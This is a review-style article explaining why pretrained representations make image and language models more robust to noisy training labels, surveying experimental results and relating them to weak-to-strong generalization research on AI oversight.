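# Why pretrained representations make models more robust to noisy training labels

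## Wrong labels, memorization and pretrained models

Label noise means wrong labels in the data used to train or fine-tune a model, such as a "cat" label on a photograph of a dog or a "favourable" label on a hostile film review. Training on such data usually makes a model less accurate on new examples, by an amount that depends on the kind of error, the model, and what the model learned beforehand. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, found that image classifiers pretrained on a large general dataset lost much less accuracy to wrong labels than classifiers trained from scratch. The reasons for this advantage are also relevant to a newer problem in AI safety, where researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's faulty labels and hope that the strong model will become more accurate than the weaker one.

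### Where wrong labels come from

Most wrong labels come from attempts to save money on labeling. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) names two cheap sources of labels, online workers without special training and the text around images on the web. The survey adds that experts also make mistakes on difficult material and that an attacker can flip labels on purpose. In the real-world datasets it covers, between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels are wrong.

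Carefully built benchmarks have fewer wrong labels, but they still contain some. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspect labels in ten standard test sets. They had five people check each flagged label, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was checked. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with rates from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches). In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, 2,916 of the 50,000 validation labels were wrong.

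Human labelling errors have causes that leave patterns. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labelling error into parts due to the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Only the last part is close to random. An ambiguous item, for example, can mislead every annotator in the same way. Chew and colleagues also warn against counting all disagreement as error, since careful people may disagree on questions such as whether a post is hateful.

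### Three kinds of label noise

Researchers describe label errors with a transition matrix, C. Its entry C_ij is the probability that an example whose true label is i has the observed label j. Each row therefore adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. The table gives two matrices for the classes dog, cat and fish. In both, 40% of the labels in every class are wrong.

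| True label | Symmetric: observed as dog / cat / fish | Asymmetric: observed as dog / cat / fish |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.35 / 0.05 |
| Cat | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.60 / 0.05 |
| Fish | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.60 |

With symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, so a dog is labelled a fish as often as a cat. With asymmetric noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class, so dogs might be mislabelled mostly as cats, and cats as dogs. Experimenters favour symmetric noise because they can add it to a clean dataset by setting a single number, but that number may not equal the proportion of wrong labels. Hendrycks and colleagues define a corruption strength s and spread that share of the labels evenly over all K classes, including the true one. The proportion of wrong labels is then s(K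 − 1)/K, or 54% for a strength of 60% and ten classes.

Instance-dependent noise varies with the input x, so the matrix becomes a function, C_ij(x). Suppose half the dog photographs are sharp and half are blurred. Annotators label the sharp ones dog, cat and fish with probabilities 0.95, 0.05 and 0, and the blurred ones with probabilities 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10. The average over all dogs is 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the same as the asymmetric row in the table. This average doesn't show that annotators usually label blurred dogs "cat".

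Human errors do behave this way. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, with three workers to each image. Single workers were wrong on about 18% of the images. Taking a majority vote cut this to 9%, and picking a wrong answer wherever any worker had given one raised it to 40%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles especially often. The team then sorted the images of each class into five clusters of similar pictures and compared the errors in each cluster with artificial errors generated using the same average rates of confusion between classes. The two differed by far more than chance would explain. An ordinary network trained on the 40% set scored 77.7% on the test images, 9 points lower than with the artificial errors.

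### Why wrong labels need not ruin a classifier

The best possible predictor of noisy labels picks the most common label for each kind of input. If errors are random and the true label remains the most common, this predictor picks the true class without any label correction. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) give the example of an input that certainly belongs to class two but is labeled as class one, two or three with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Class two is still the best guess, even though 40% of the labels for such inputs are wrong.

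They also proved that if the input fully determines the true class, the best predictor of noisy labels is also the best predictor of true labels exactly when the diagonal entry is the largest in each row of C(x), for every x. The share of wrong labels can then approach (K − 1)/K, or 90% with ten classes. The requirement is much stricter if the input does not fully determine the class. In that case, only noise that is symmetric at each input is harmless for every possible data distribution, though the noise rate may vary between inputs.

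An example with the asymmetric matrix above shows why. If a murky picture is a fish with probability 0.45, a dog with probability 0.40 and a cat with probability 0.15, its observed label will be "dog" with probability 0.38, "cat" with 0.32 and "fish" with 0.30. A perfect predictor of the noisy labels would therefore predict dog, even though fish is the most likely true class.

Even harmless noise increases the amount of data needed. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, the lead of the right class over the next most likely class shrinks from 1 to 0.3. Their upper bound on the extra error from a finite sample is inversely proportional to that relative lead and to the square root of the number of examples. Matching the guarantee for clean labels therefore takes about eleven times as many examples.

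### Memorization

All of this applies to the best predictor of noisy labels on new inputs. A large neural network may never learn that predictor, because it can fit the training labels one by one instead. Memorization means fitting a wrong training label that no general pattern predicts.

In a classic demonstration of memorization, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the settings. An Inception-style network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and about 10% on the test images, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, with about a million random labels in 1,000 categories, training accuracy reached 95.2%. Training took only a little longer than with true labels.

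Their experiments with partly random labels are more relevant to label noise. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as corruption increased. So at intermediate levels, the networks had learned the remaining pattern and also memorized the errors. Common safeguards against overfitting do not remove the problem. Song and colleagues used four of them when training a network on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, with 40% symmetric noise. Its test accuracy was still well below that of a network trained on clean labels.

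Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on data with 60% of the labels corrupted and found that continued training eventually made it worse. This happens because networks tend to fit the pattern behind the correct labels first and memorize the wrong ones later. Researchers still use random labels to study this process. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) uses them to examine whether separately trained networks make similar predictions on images outside their training data.

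### Pretraining, linear probes and fine-tuning

Pretraining is training on a large general dataset before the model sees any labels for the task at hand. In supervised pretraining, the general dataset has its own labels, as when a network learns ImageNet's 1,000 categories before being adapted to medical scans. Self-supervised pretraining derives its training signal from the data alone, as when a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Contrastive learning is a self-supervised method for images that trains the network to give two altered versions of the same picture, such as two different crops, similar internal representations and different pictures dissimilar ones.

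A pretrained representation is the vector of internal activations that a pretrained model computes for an input. Errors in the pretraining data, such as wrong labels in ImageNet, are separate from label noise in the later task.

Two common ways to use a pretrained model are linear probing and fine-tuning. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen representations. For each class, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and it predicts the class with the highest sum. With 1,000 numbers per image and ten classes, a probe has about 10,000 adjustable weights, which is too few to fit 50,000 random labels. The small Inception network that memorized CIFAR-10 had 1.6 million. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model's own weights on the task labels. This can adapt the representation to the task and usually gives higher accuracy when the labels are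 good, but it also makes the model able to memorize wrong labels again.

Zhu and colleagues recommend the linear probe for noisy data partly because wrong labels cannot damage a representation pretrained without the task's labels, and because the simple classifier on top has little capacity to overfit.

### Robustness is not the same as accuracy

Robustness to label noise is how slowly test accuracy falls as the noise rate grows. It is separate from accuracy when training on clean labels, and a model can have one without the other. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR images, a linear classifier on raw pixels was robust but inaccurate, with low accuracy that barely fell as noise increased. A deep network trained from scratch was much more accurate on clean labels, but its accuracy dropped as noise increased. Linear probes on pretrained representations started with high accuracy that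 barely fell, and their accuracy depended on the quality of the representation.

If a pretrained model beats one trained from scratch by 10 points at 40% label noise and by the same 10 points at zero noise, pretraining has made it more accurate but no more robust. Some summary figures combine the two effects. Hendrycks and colleagues report the area under the curve of test error across eleven corruption strengths, which shrinks if error starts lower or if it rises more slowly as corruption increases. Their error curves do show a slower rise for pretrained models.

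### Learning from a weaker teacher

The second setting with faulty labels comes from research on AI oversight. Humans may one day have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, at the AI company OpenAI, built a stand-in for that situation with two models. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, let it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels. This is weak-to-strong training; the small model is the teacher and the large one the student. For comparison they also fine-tuned the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. Their score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

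PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 84%, the student has closed 12 of the 24 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. Because the PGR is a ratio, it is unreliable when the teacher and ceiling are close together, since a point or two of random variation can then change it a lot.

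Students in these experiments nearly always outperformed their teachers, and Burns and colleagues offered an intuition for when this should happen. They argued that the strong model already has good representations of many tasks from pretraining, so training on the weak labels only needs to bring out an existing capability. On this view, the student outperforms its teacher when the target concept is already salient in the student's representations, meaning roughly that it is easier to pick out than other patterns that would fit the same labels. They proposed the accuracy of a linear probe as one possible measure of salience, and listed defining salience well as an open problem.

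Weak-to-strong training resembles learning from noisy labels because in both cases a model trains on labels that are partly wrong, and succeeds only if it learns something better than those labels. The two problems already share methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. One method the agents invented estimates the teacher's error rates as a function of the input, which is in effect an instance-dependent transition matrix. It reached a PGR of 0.78 with small models, but when the team tried it on a much larger production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

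The strongest part of the noisy-label argument is that random errors cancel out over many examples, because similar inputs receive different labels. The analogy is weakest here, because a teacher model makes the same mistake every time it meets the same input, and often on similar inputs too. If it labels all blurred dogs as cats, more data will only reinforce the error. Burns and colleagues accept that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its teacher's labels should copy the teacher perfectly and score a PGR of zero. When a real student does better, the cause must be something other than the averaging of random errors.

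## Image experiments: how much pretraining helps

Hendrycks and colleagues ran their label-noise experiments in reply to *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018), which questioned whether pretraining was necessary. That paper compared networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random ones. Both learned to detect objects in COCO, a collection of about 118,000 everyday photographs. After a typical training run, the pretrained network had an average precision (a standard score for object detection) of 40.3, against 36.8 for the network that started from random weights. When both trained for three times as long, the network that started from random weights caught up, scoring 41.3 against the pretrained network's 41.1.

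The same thing happened with only 10,000 training images, where the scores were 26.0 with pretraining and 25.9 without. But with 1,000 images, the scores were 9.9 with pretraining and 3.5 without. He and colleagues concluded that pretraining speeds up learning but does not necessarily improve the final model unless data are very scarce. They also warned that short training runs make training from scratch look worse than it is.

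Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this for clean data, but argued that a network cannot catch up by training longer when many of its labels are wrong, because it spends the extra training memorizing the errors.

### The 2019 experiment

They pretrained a network on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with corrupted labels. They varied the corruption strength from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and trained other networks from scratch on the same data. The area under the error curve is roughly the average error over all strengths, so lower is better. Part of this area is unavoidable without some correct labels, because at full strength the labels carry no information. The error on CIFAR-10 is then about 90%, which adds about 4.5 to the area.

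| Dataset and starting point | No correction | Forward correction | Gold Loss Correction, 5% trusted labels | Gold Loss Correction, 10% trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 | 28.4 |

Forward correction estimates the transition matrix from the noisy data and uses it to adjust the training. Gold Loss Correction estimates the matrix using a small set of trusted labels. Pretraining alone cut the area by 45% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100, far more than Forward correction did for networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, pretraining with 5% trusted labels gave an area of 7.2, compared with 14.0 for training from scratch with the same labels and 11.5 with twice as many.

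The exception is Forward correction on CIFAR-100, where the pretrained network did worse with the correction (42.8) than without it (39.1). Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that researchers should test noise-correction methods on pretrained networks, since a method that helps a network trained from scratch may not help a pretrained one. However, they used a learning rate ten times higher in the pretrained runs with a correction, so the correction itself may not have caused the worse result.

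Pretraining helped even when the network had not already learned CIFAR-10's categories from ImageNet's mostly correct labels. When the team removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and pretrained again, the area was 14.5, slightly better than with all the classes. The choice of pretraining data still mattered. Pretraining on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, gave areas of 19.3 on CIFAR-10 and 49.5 on CIFAR-100, which is better than training from scratch but clearly worse than ImageNet. The gain also varied with the type of network. With a simpler convolutional design, pretraining lowered the area from 23.7 to 14.8 on CIFAR-10 but only from 46.5 to 41.0 on CIFAR-100.

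### Was it the pretraining or the gentler training?

The two groups of networks in this experiment differed in their training settings as well as their starting weights. The networks without pretraining trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) at an initial learning rate of 0.1. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. These networks also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to limit overfitting. The pretrained networks without label correction trained for 10 epochs at a rate of 0.001, without dropout. The number of epochs times the learning rate, a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, was a thousand times smaller for the pretrained networks.

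Networks memorize wrong labels late in training, so a network that moves only a little from its starting point has less opportunity to memorize them, whatever that starting point is. Some of the measured gain from pretraining could therefore come from brief training with small updates. A network trained from scratch can get part of that benefit if training stops early.

The two explanations are not fully separate. A network with random weights would learn little in 10 epochs at a rate of 0.001, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that pretraining helps because a short period of fine-tuning is enough. But the fairest comparison is with a network trained from scratch and stopped at its best point, and the areas they report do not include one.

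### Longer fine-tuning after contrastive pretraining

Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, fine-tuned their pretrained networks for much longer, 120 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. They compared supervised pretraining on small ImageNet pictures, as in the 2019 experiment, with SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method. They ran SimCLR for 1,000 epochs on the CIFAR images without labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent after ordinary training with symmetric noise. A corruption strength of 90% makes 81% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong.

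| Corruption strength | CIFAR-10: scratch / ImageNet / SimCLR | CIFAR-100: scratch / ImageNet / SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.1 / 96.5 / 94.6 | 74.4 / 81.5 / 75.4 |
| 20% | 86.8 / 92.4 / 93.3 | 62.0 / 70.3 / 72.0 |
| 50% | 79.4 / 91.6 / 92.0 | 46.7 / 65.8 / 67.9 |
| 80% | 62.9 / 83.3 / 88.8 | 19.9 / 54.3 / 59.8 |
| 90% | 42.7 / 62.7 / 82.9 | 10.1 / 38.9 / 52.1 |

SimCLR pretraining made almost no difference with clean labels, but it raised accuracy by 40 points on both datasets at a noise strength of 90%. Nearly all of its benefit in this experiment was therefore robustness to label noise rather than better general accuracy.

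Gentle fine-tuning probably explains only a small part of ImageNet pretraining's advantage. If we join the CIFAR-10 results with straight lines and assume 90% error at full corruption, the areas under the error curves are about 27.6 from scratch, 16.4 with ImageNet weights and 13.1 with SimCLR. The first two are close to the 28.7 and 15.9 that Hendrycks and colleagues found. ImageNet pretraining kept its advantage even though the fine-tuning here ran for twelve times as many epochs at ten times the learning rate.

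The comparison is still not entirely fair. Ghosh and Lan took the from-scratch results from other papers, which used a smaller network and different settings. They also set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images for validation, which could have helped them choose when to stop training.

Pretraining followed by ordinary training did not always beat methods designed for noisy labels. DivideMix, which treats examples with a high training loss as probably mislabelled and ignores their labels, scored 93.2% on CIFAR-10 at 80% label noise without pretraining. Ordinary training after SimCLR pretraining scored 88.8%. At 90% noise, SimCLR did better, with 82.9% against 76.0% for DivideMix.

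### Equal training on the noisy labels

In *Pre-train to Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) used the same 18-layer design for every network and gave each one 10 epochs of supervised training with the same optimizer. An earlier method, Contrast to Divide, combined contrastive pretraining with algorithms such as DivideMix. Szczecina and colleagues left those algorithms out to measure the effect of pretraining alone. The table shows their CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs. Pretraining consisted of 100 epochs of SimCLR on the same images.

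| Noise rate | From scratch | ImageNet weights | SimCLR | SimCLR's lead over scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.27 | 89.43 | 88.63 | 5.36 |
| 20% | 80.42 | 87.25 | 86.46 | 6.04 |
| 40% | 73.00 | 81.88 | 82.76 | 9.76 |
| 60% | 59.50 | 74.02 | 77.50 | 18.00 |
| 80% | 27.28 | 33.67 | 57.16 | 29.88 |

The accuracy gain from pretraining is small when most labels are right and grows quickly once more than about half are wrong. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where Barlow Twins gave the best results. This self-supervised method compares altered versions of a picture but does not push the representations of different pictures apart. It raised accuracy from 56.2% to 62.8% with clean labels, from 41.4% to 53.1% at 40% noise, and from 9.7% to 30.9% at 80% noise.

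Ten epochs is a short run for a network that starts from random weights, which is the problem He and colleagues warned about. With clean labels, the network trained from scratch reached only 83.3%, while the comparable network in Ghosh and Lan's table reached 95.1%. Much of the five-point lead at zero noise would probably disappear with more training.

Szczecina and colleagues therefore extended the supervised training to 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise. Networks trained from scratch took longer to reach their peak and then lost accuracy quickly as they fitted the wrong labels. Pretrained networks reached higher accuracy and declined more slowly.

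A medical study compares pretraining with early stopping more directly. In *Improving Medical Image Classification in Noisy Labels Using Only Self-supervised Pretraining*, Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2023) trained all their networks for 50 epochs with the same settings and recorded both the best test accuracy at any epoch and the average over the last five. On microscope images of nine classes of tissue, SimCLR pretraining improved both figures at every noise rate they tried, from 50% to 80%. Choosing the best epoch using the test labels gave the networks trained from scratch ideal early stopping, but they were still less accurate than the pretrained ones. Early stopping therefore explains some of the difference at the end of a long training run, but pretraining also has a separate benefit.

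None of these studies equalises total computation, since pretraining adds computation that the networks trained from scratch don't get. He and colleagues would compensate by training those networks for longer. With heavily corrupted labels this would not help, because the networks had already passed their peak accuracy.

### ImageNet weights or pretraining on the task's own images

ImageNet weights and SimCLR did about equally well on CIFAR-10 up to 40% noise, but at 80% SimCLR was ahead by more than 23 points. In Szczecina and colleagues' figures, ImageNet weights still beat training from scratch by 14.5 points at 60% noise and 6.4 points at 80%, although they write that the weights give "little to no advantage" at high noise. Ghosh and Lan also found SimCLR ahead of ImageNet weights, by 20 points on CIFAR-10 at a corruption strength of 90%.

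Szczecina and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the features fit the task before any training on its labels. When they plotted the representations of CIFAR-10 images, those from SimCLR already formed clusters that matched the classes, while those from ImageNet weights did not. A network that starts from ImageNet weights must therefore rely more on the noisy labels to separate the classes.

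Clothing-1M, a set of about a million pictures from shopping websites, is a more realistic test. Its labels come from the text around the pictures, and nearly 40% are wrong. Ghosh and Lan reached 73.3% accuracy with SimCLR, against a published 68.9% with ImageNet weights. They noted that only two of the 14 clothing classes appear in ImageNet. Szczecina and colleagues found that 20 epochs of SimCLR on the clothing pictures were enough to beat ImageNet weights.

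However, in-domain pretraining needs enough images. When Szczecina and colleagues trained networks to outline objects using only about 1,500 labelled images, starting from ImageNet weights worked far better than using SimCLR alone. Starting from ImageNet weights and then running SimCLR on the task's own images worked best.

They also tested vision transformers, a newer type of network, on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images of land use. As label noise rose from zero to 40%, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.2% when training from scratch, but only from 97.6% to 96.2% after pretraining on the satellite images with the best of seven self-supervised methods. With DINOv2, a model that Meta pretrained on a very large collection of web images, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 92.9% with fine-tuning and from 94.4% to 92.6% with a linear probe. Fine-tuning was slightly more accurate at 40% noise, but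 the probe lost less than half as much accuracy.

### Human and asymmetric errors

The largest gains all occur under symmetric noise. Szczecina and colleagues also used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR images.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | From scratch | SimCLR | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, about 10% | 81.14 | 85.84 | 4.70 |
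| CIFAR-10N, about 40% | 72.73 | 78.71 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-100N, about 40% | 43.91 | 47.60 | 3.69 |

Pretraining helped each time, but it added almost no robustness here, since its lead hardly grew with the number of errors. With clean labels, SimCLR was already ahead by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points on CIFAR-100. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were human errors, the network trained from scratch lost 10.5 points and the pretrained one lost 9.9. On CIFAR-100, they lost 12.3 and 11.8 points.

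With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the network trained from scratch lost about as much as with human errors (10.3 points), while the pretrained network lost only 5.9. Pretraining seems to have protected against random mistakes much better than against human ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because the team pretrained for 100 epochs for the clean and symmetric labels, but for the human labels they used 50 on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because they found that most of the benefit of pretraining on CIFAR-10 comes within 50 epochs.

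Results with artificial asymmetric noise fall in between. Ghosh and Lan changed 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to a particular similar class. SimCLR pretraining raised accuracy from 42.7% to 54.3%. But the pretrained network's accuracy was still 21 points lower than with clean labels, almost three times the drop at a symmetric corruption strength of 50%. ELR, a method designed for noisy labels, reached 73.7% without pretraining.

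### Medical images and tabular data

Medical images are a natural use for this kind of pretraining because labeling them correctly requires experts. *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, a second study by Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), compared eight self-supervised methods on five medical datasets, always combined with a training algorithm designed for noisy labels. Contrastive methods generally helped most. Two methods that learn by reconstructing or generating images and two that learn by solving picture puzzles gave worse results than no pretraining. Pretraining helped less when images were mislabeled only as related classes than when the noise was symmetric.

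In the earlier study by Khanal and colleagues, SimCLR helped on chest X-rays with three classes (COVID-19, other infections and normal) at noise rates of 50% and 60%. At 70% and 80%, SimCLR and two of the other three pretraining methods did worse than training from scratch. Khanal and colleagues suggest that SimCLR's image alterations may hide subtle features of X-rays. A simpler possible explanation is that the true label is no longer the most common one at these noise rates. With three classes and 70% symmetric noise, each wrong label has a probability of 35% and the true label only 30%, so a network that learns the pattern in the noisy labels well will predict a wrong class.

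Better pretraining does not guarantee more robustness either. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained models on 15,000 chest X-rays. They measured the chance that a model ranks an X-ray with a given finding above one without it, so guessing scores 50%. With clean labels, DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, scored highest, at 90.3% against 86.4% for ImageNet weights. At 40% label noise it fell to 77.9%, the lowest of the three and below the 80.7% for ImageNet weights.

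For tabular data, the evidence shows that pretraining improves accuracy but adds no extra robustness to noisy labels. *SCARF* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) adapted contrastive pretraining to tables by replacing random entries in a row with values from other rows. On 69 datasets, the average relative gain in accuracy was 2.35% with clean labels and 2.26% with 30% of the labels redrawn at random, excluding datasets where the difference was too unclear. Bahri and colleagues stopped training both the pretrained networks and those trained from scratch when accuracy on clean validation labels no longer improved, which protects a network trained from scratch against memorization. That may be one reason the gain did not grow with noise, although in the image experiments it also grew only modestly at 30% noise.

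The benefit of pretraining may also depend on the amount of labelled data. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that a vision transformer trained from scratch on all 1.28 million ImageNet images was slightly more accurate when half the training labels were wrong, which the paper attributes to extra training computation. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR lost accuracy in the same study. Most of the large gains from pretraining come from datasets of 100,000 images or fewer. They may shrink on tasks with millions of randomly corrupted labels, where the noise reduces accuracy little and pretraining has less to recover.

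## Language models trained on wrong labels

Burns and colleagues ran most of their weak-to-strong experiments on language models, so the image results are relevant to those experiments only if pretraining protects language models too. This is harder to establish than it is for images, where researchers can train the same network with and without pretraining. A large language model with random weights would learn very little from a few thousand labelled texts, so most language studies measure how much accuracy a pretrained model loses as noise increases, without showing how much more it would have lost without pretraining.

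### BERT and random errors

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) studied how BERT, a 2018 model pretrained by filling in missing words, learns from wrong labels in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned it on CoNLL03, a set of news sentences in which each word has a label such as "person", "location" or "none". They randomly permuted up to 50% of the training labels and found that learning had three phases.

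In the fitting phase, BERT's scores on the training and validation data rise quickly. In the settling phase, both scores stay almost flat for several epochs, and BERT does not fit the wrong labels. In the memorization phase, it fits them and its validation score falls. More noise makes the settling phase shorter. With 30% noise, the validation score during the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels.

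A BERT with the same architecture but random weights scored lower and had no settling phase. Its accuracy on the wrong labels rose steadily throughout training. Pretraining therefore made BERT more robust as well as more accurate. However, an image network pretrained on ImageNet had no clear settling phase on CIFAR-10, so pretraining does not always produce one. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on arithmetic similarly gave the right answers at first, even to mislabelled sums, and memorized the wrong labels later.

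BERT was robust to wrong labels but weak on rare classes. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences containing locations, BERT needed about 25 examples before it predicted any locations, and about 100 before its score levelled off. On a biomedical dataset, it needed almost 50 examples to start predicting the rare class. The robustness and the weakness probably have the same cause, since a few correct examples of a rare class look much like a few labelling errors.

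### BERT and realistic errors

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, compared random errors with errors from automatic labelling rules. On AG-News, a set of 108,000 news items in four topics, they changed 70% of the training labels at random, and test accuracy fell by only about 10%. At this noise rate, the true label is still the most common, at 30% against 23% for each wrong label.

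The second test used news in Hausa, a West African language, with labels from simple rules. One rule labelled a text "Africa" if it contained the name of an African country or capital. About half the labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with training on clean labels. The dataset has only 2,045 short training texts, so its small size may explain part of the drop.

The training losses suggest the type of error matters too. A high loss means the model gives the label a low probability. With random errors, wrong labels had much higher losses than correct ones when training stopped. With rule-based labels, the two groups were harder to separate by loss, which suggests that BERT was learning correct and wrong labels at similar speeds. Four methods designed for noisy labels hardly helped, with gains of less than 4% on random errors and less than 1.5% on rule-based ones.

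*NoiseBench* (2024) reports a similar difference between real and simulated errors for labelling names in text. Models immediately memorized real errors from crowd workers, automatic rules and language models, but memorized simulated errors only after a delay. On the crowd workers' labels, a small version of BERT overfitted whether or not it was pretrained. This fits the image results, where pretraining added little robustness to human errors.

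### Larger models and flipped labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers three newer models: GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2 with 500 million and Llama-2 with 7 billion. The researchers fine-tuned them on 10,000 Yelp reviews, 10,000 reading questions and 20,000 English sentences with French translations. To create wrong labels, they swapped "positive" and "negative" for the reviews and substituted unrelated answers or translations in the other two tasks. The table's scores are accuracy for sentiment, word overlap with the correct answer for questions, and overlap with a reference translation for translation. Higher is better for all three.

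| Task and model | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
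| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

The models mostly tolerated 20% label noise, but some lost a lot of accuracy at 30% or 40%. Typing and grammar mistakes in the input texts had little effect in most cases.

These losses are not directly comparable with those on CIFAR-10, because 40% noise leaves the true label a smaller lead when there are only two classes. An example then has a 60% chance of carrying its true label and a 40% chance of carrying the wrong one, whereas with ten classes and symmetric noise, each wrong label has a chance of less than 7%. Under the bound from Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, the 20-point lead with two classes requires 25 times as many examples to match the guarantee for clean labels.

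GPT-2's score of 75.5% comes from a test in which the researchers flipped labels they had selected for their influence on the model. When they flipped 40% of the labels at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3%.

Single runs can be misleading too. The Llama-2 sentiment test at 40% noise was repeated with three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data. The model scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. With clean labels, it scored at least 94% each time. The score can fall below 50% because the model has to write out the label, and any other text counts as wrong. The variation between seeds may also explain why Llama-2 did better on questions at 40% noise than at 30%.

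The researchers compared the representations of models trained on clean and noisy labels, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two models arrange the examples in the same way. The early layers stayed similar, while the later layers, which hold most of the task information, usually changed more. For Llama-2 on sentiment, two models trained on clean labels with different seeds had a similarity of at least 0.89, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 under noise. Representations changed even for examples where the prediction stayed the same. Fine-tuning on wrong labels can therefore distort a pretrained representation.

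### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between a linear probe and full fine-tuning. It freezes the pretrained weights and adds a trainable correction to selected weight matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few trainable weights. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

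This restriction might make wrong labels harder to memorize. According to the 2026 study's review of earlier work, Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) found that LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%. But in the 2026 study's own test, with 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. The test covered only one small model on one task, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

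Low-rank corrections can also have many trainable weights. For sentiment, the researchers gave Llama-2 rank-32 corrections to seven matrices in every layer, which made about 80 million trainable weights for 10,000 labels. That is about 50 times as many as in the Inception network that memorized random CIFAR-10 labels, so LoRA probably leaves enough capacity for memorization.

### Models of the same size can differ greatly

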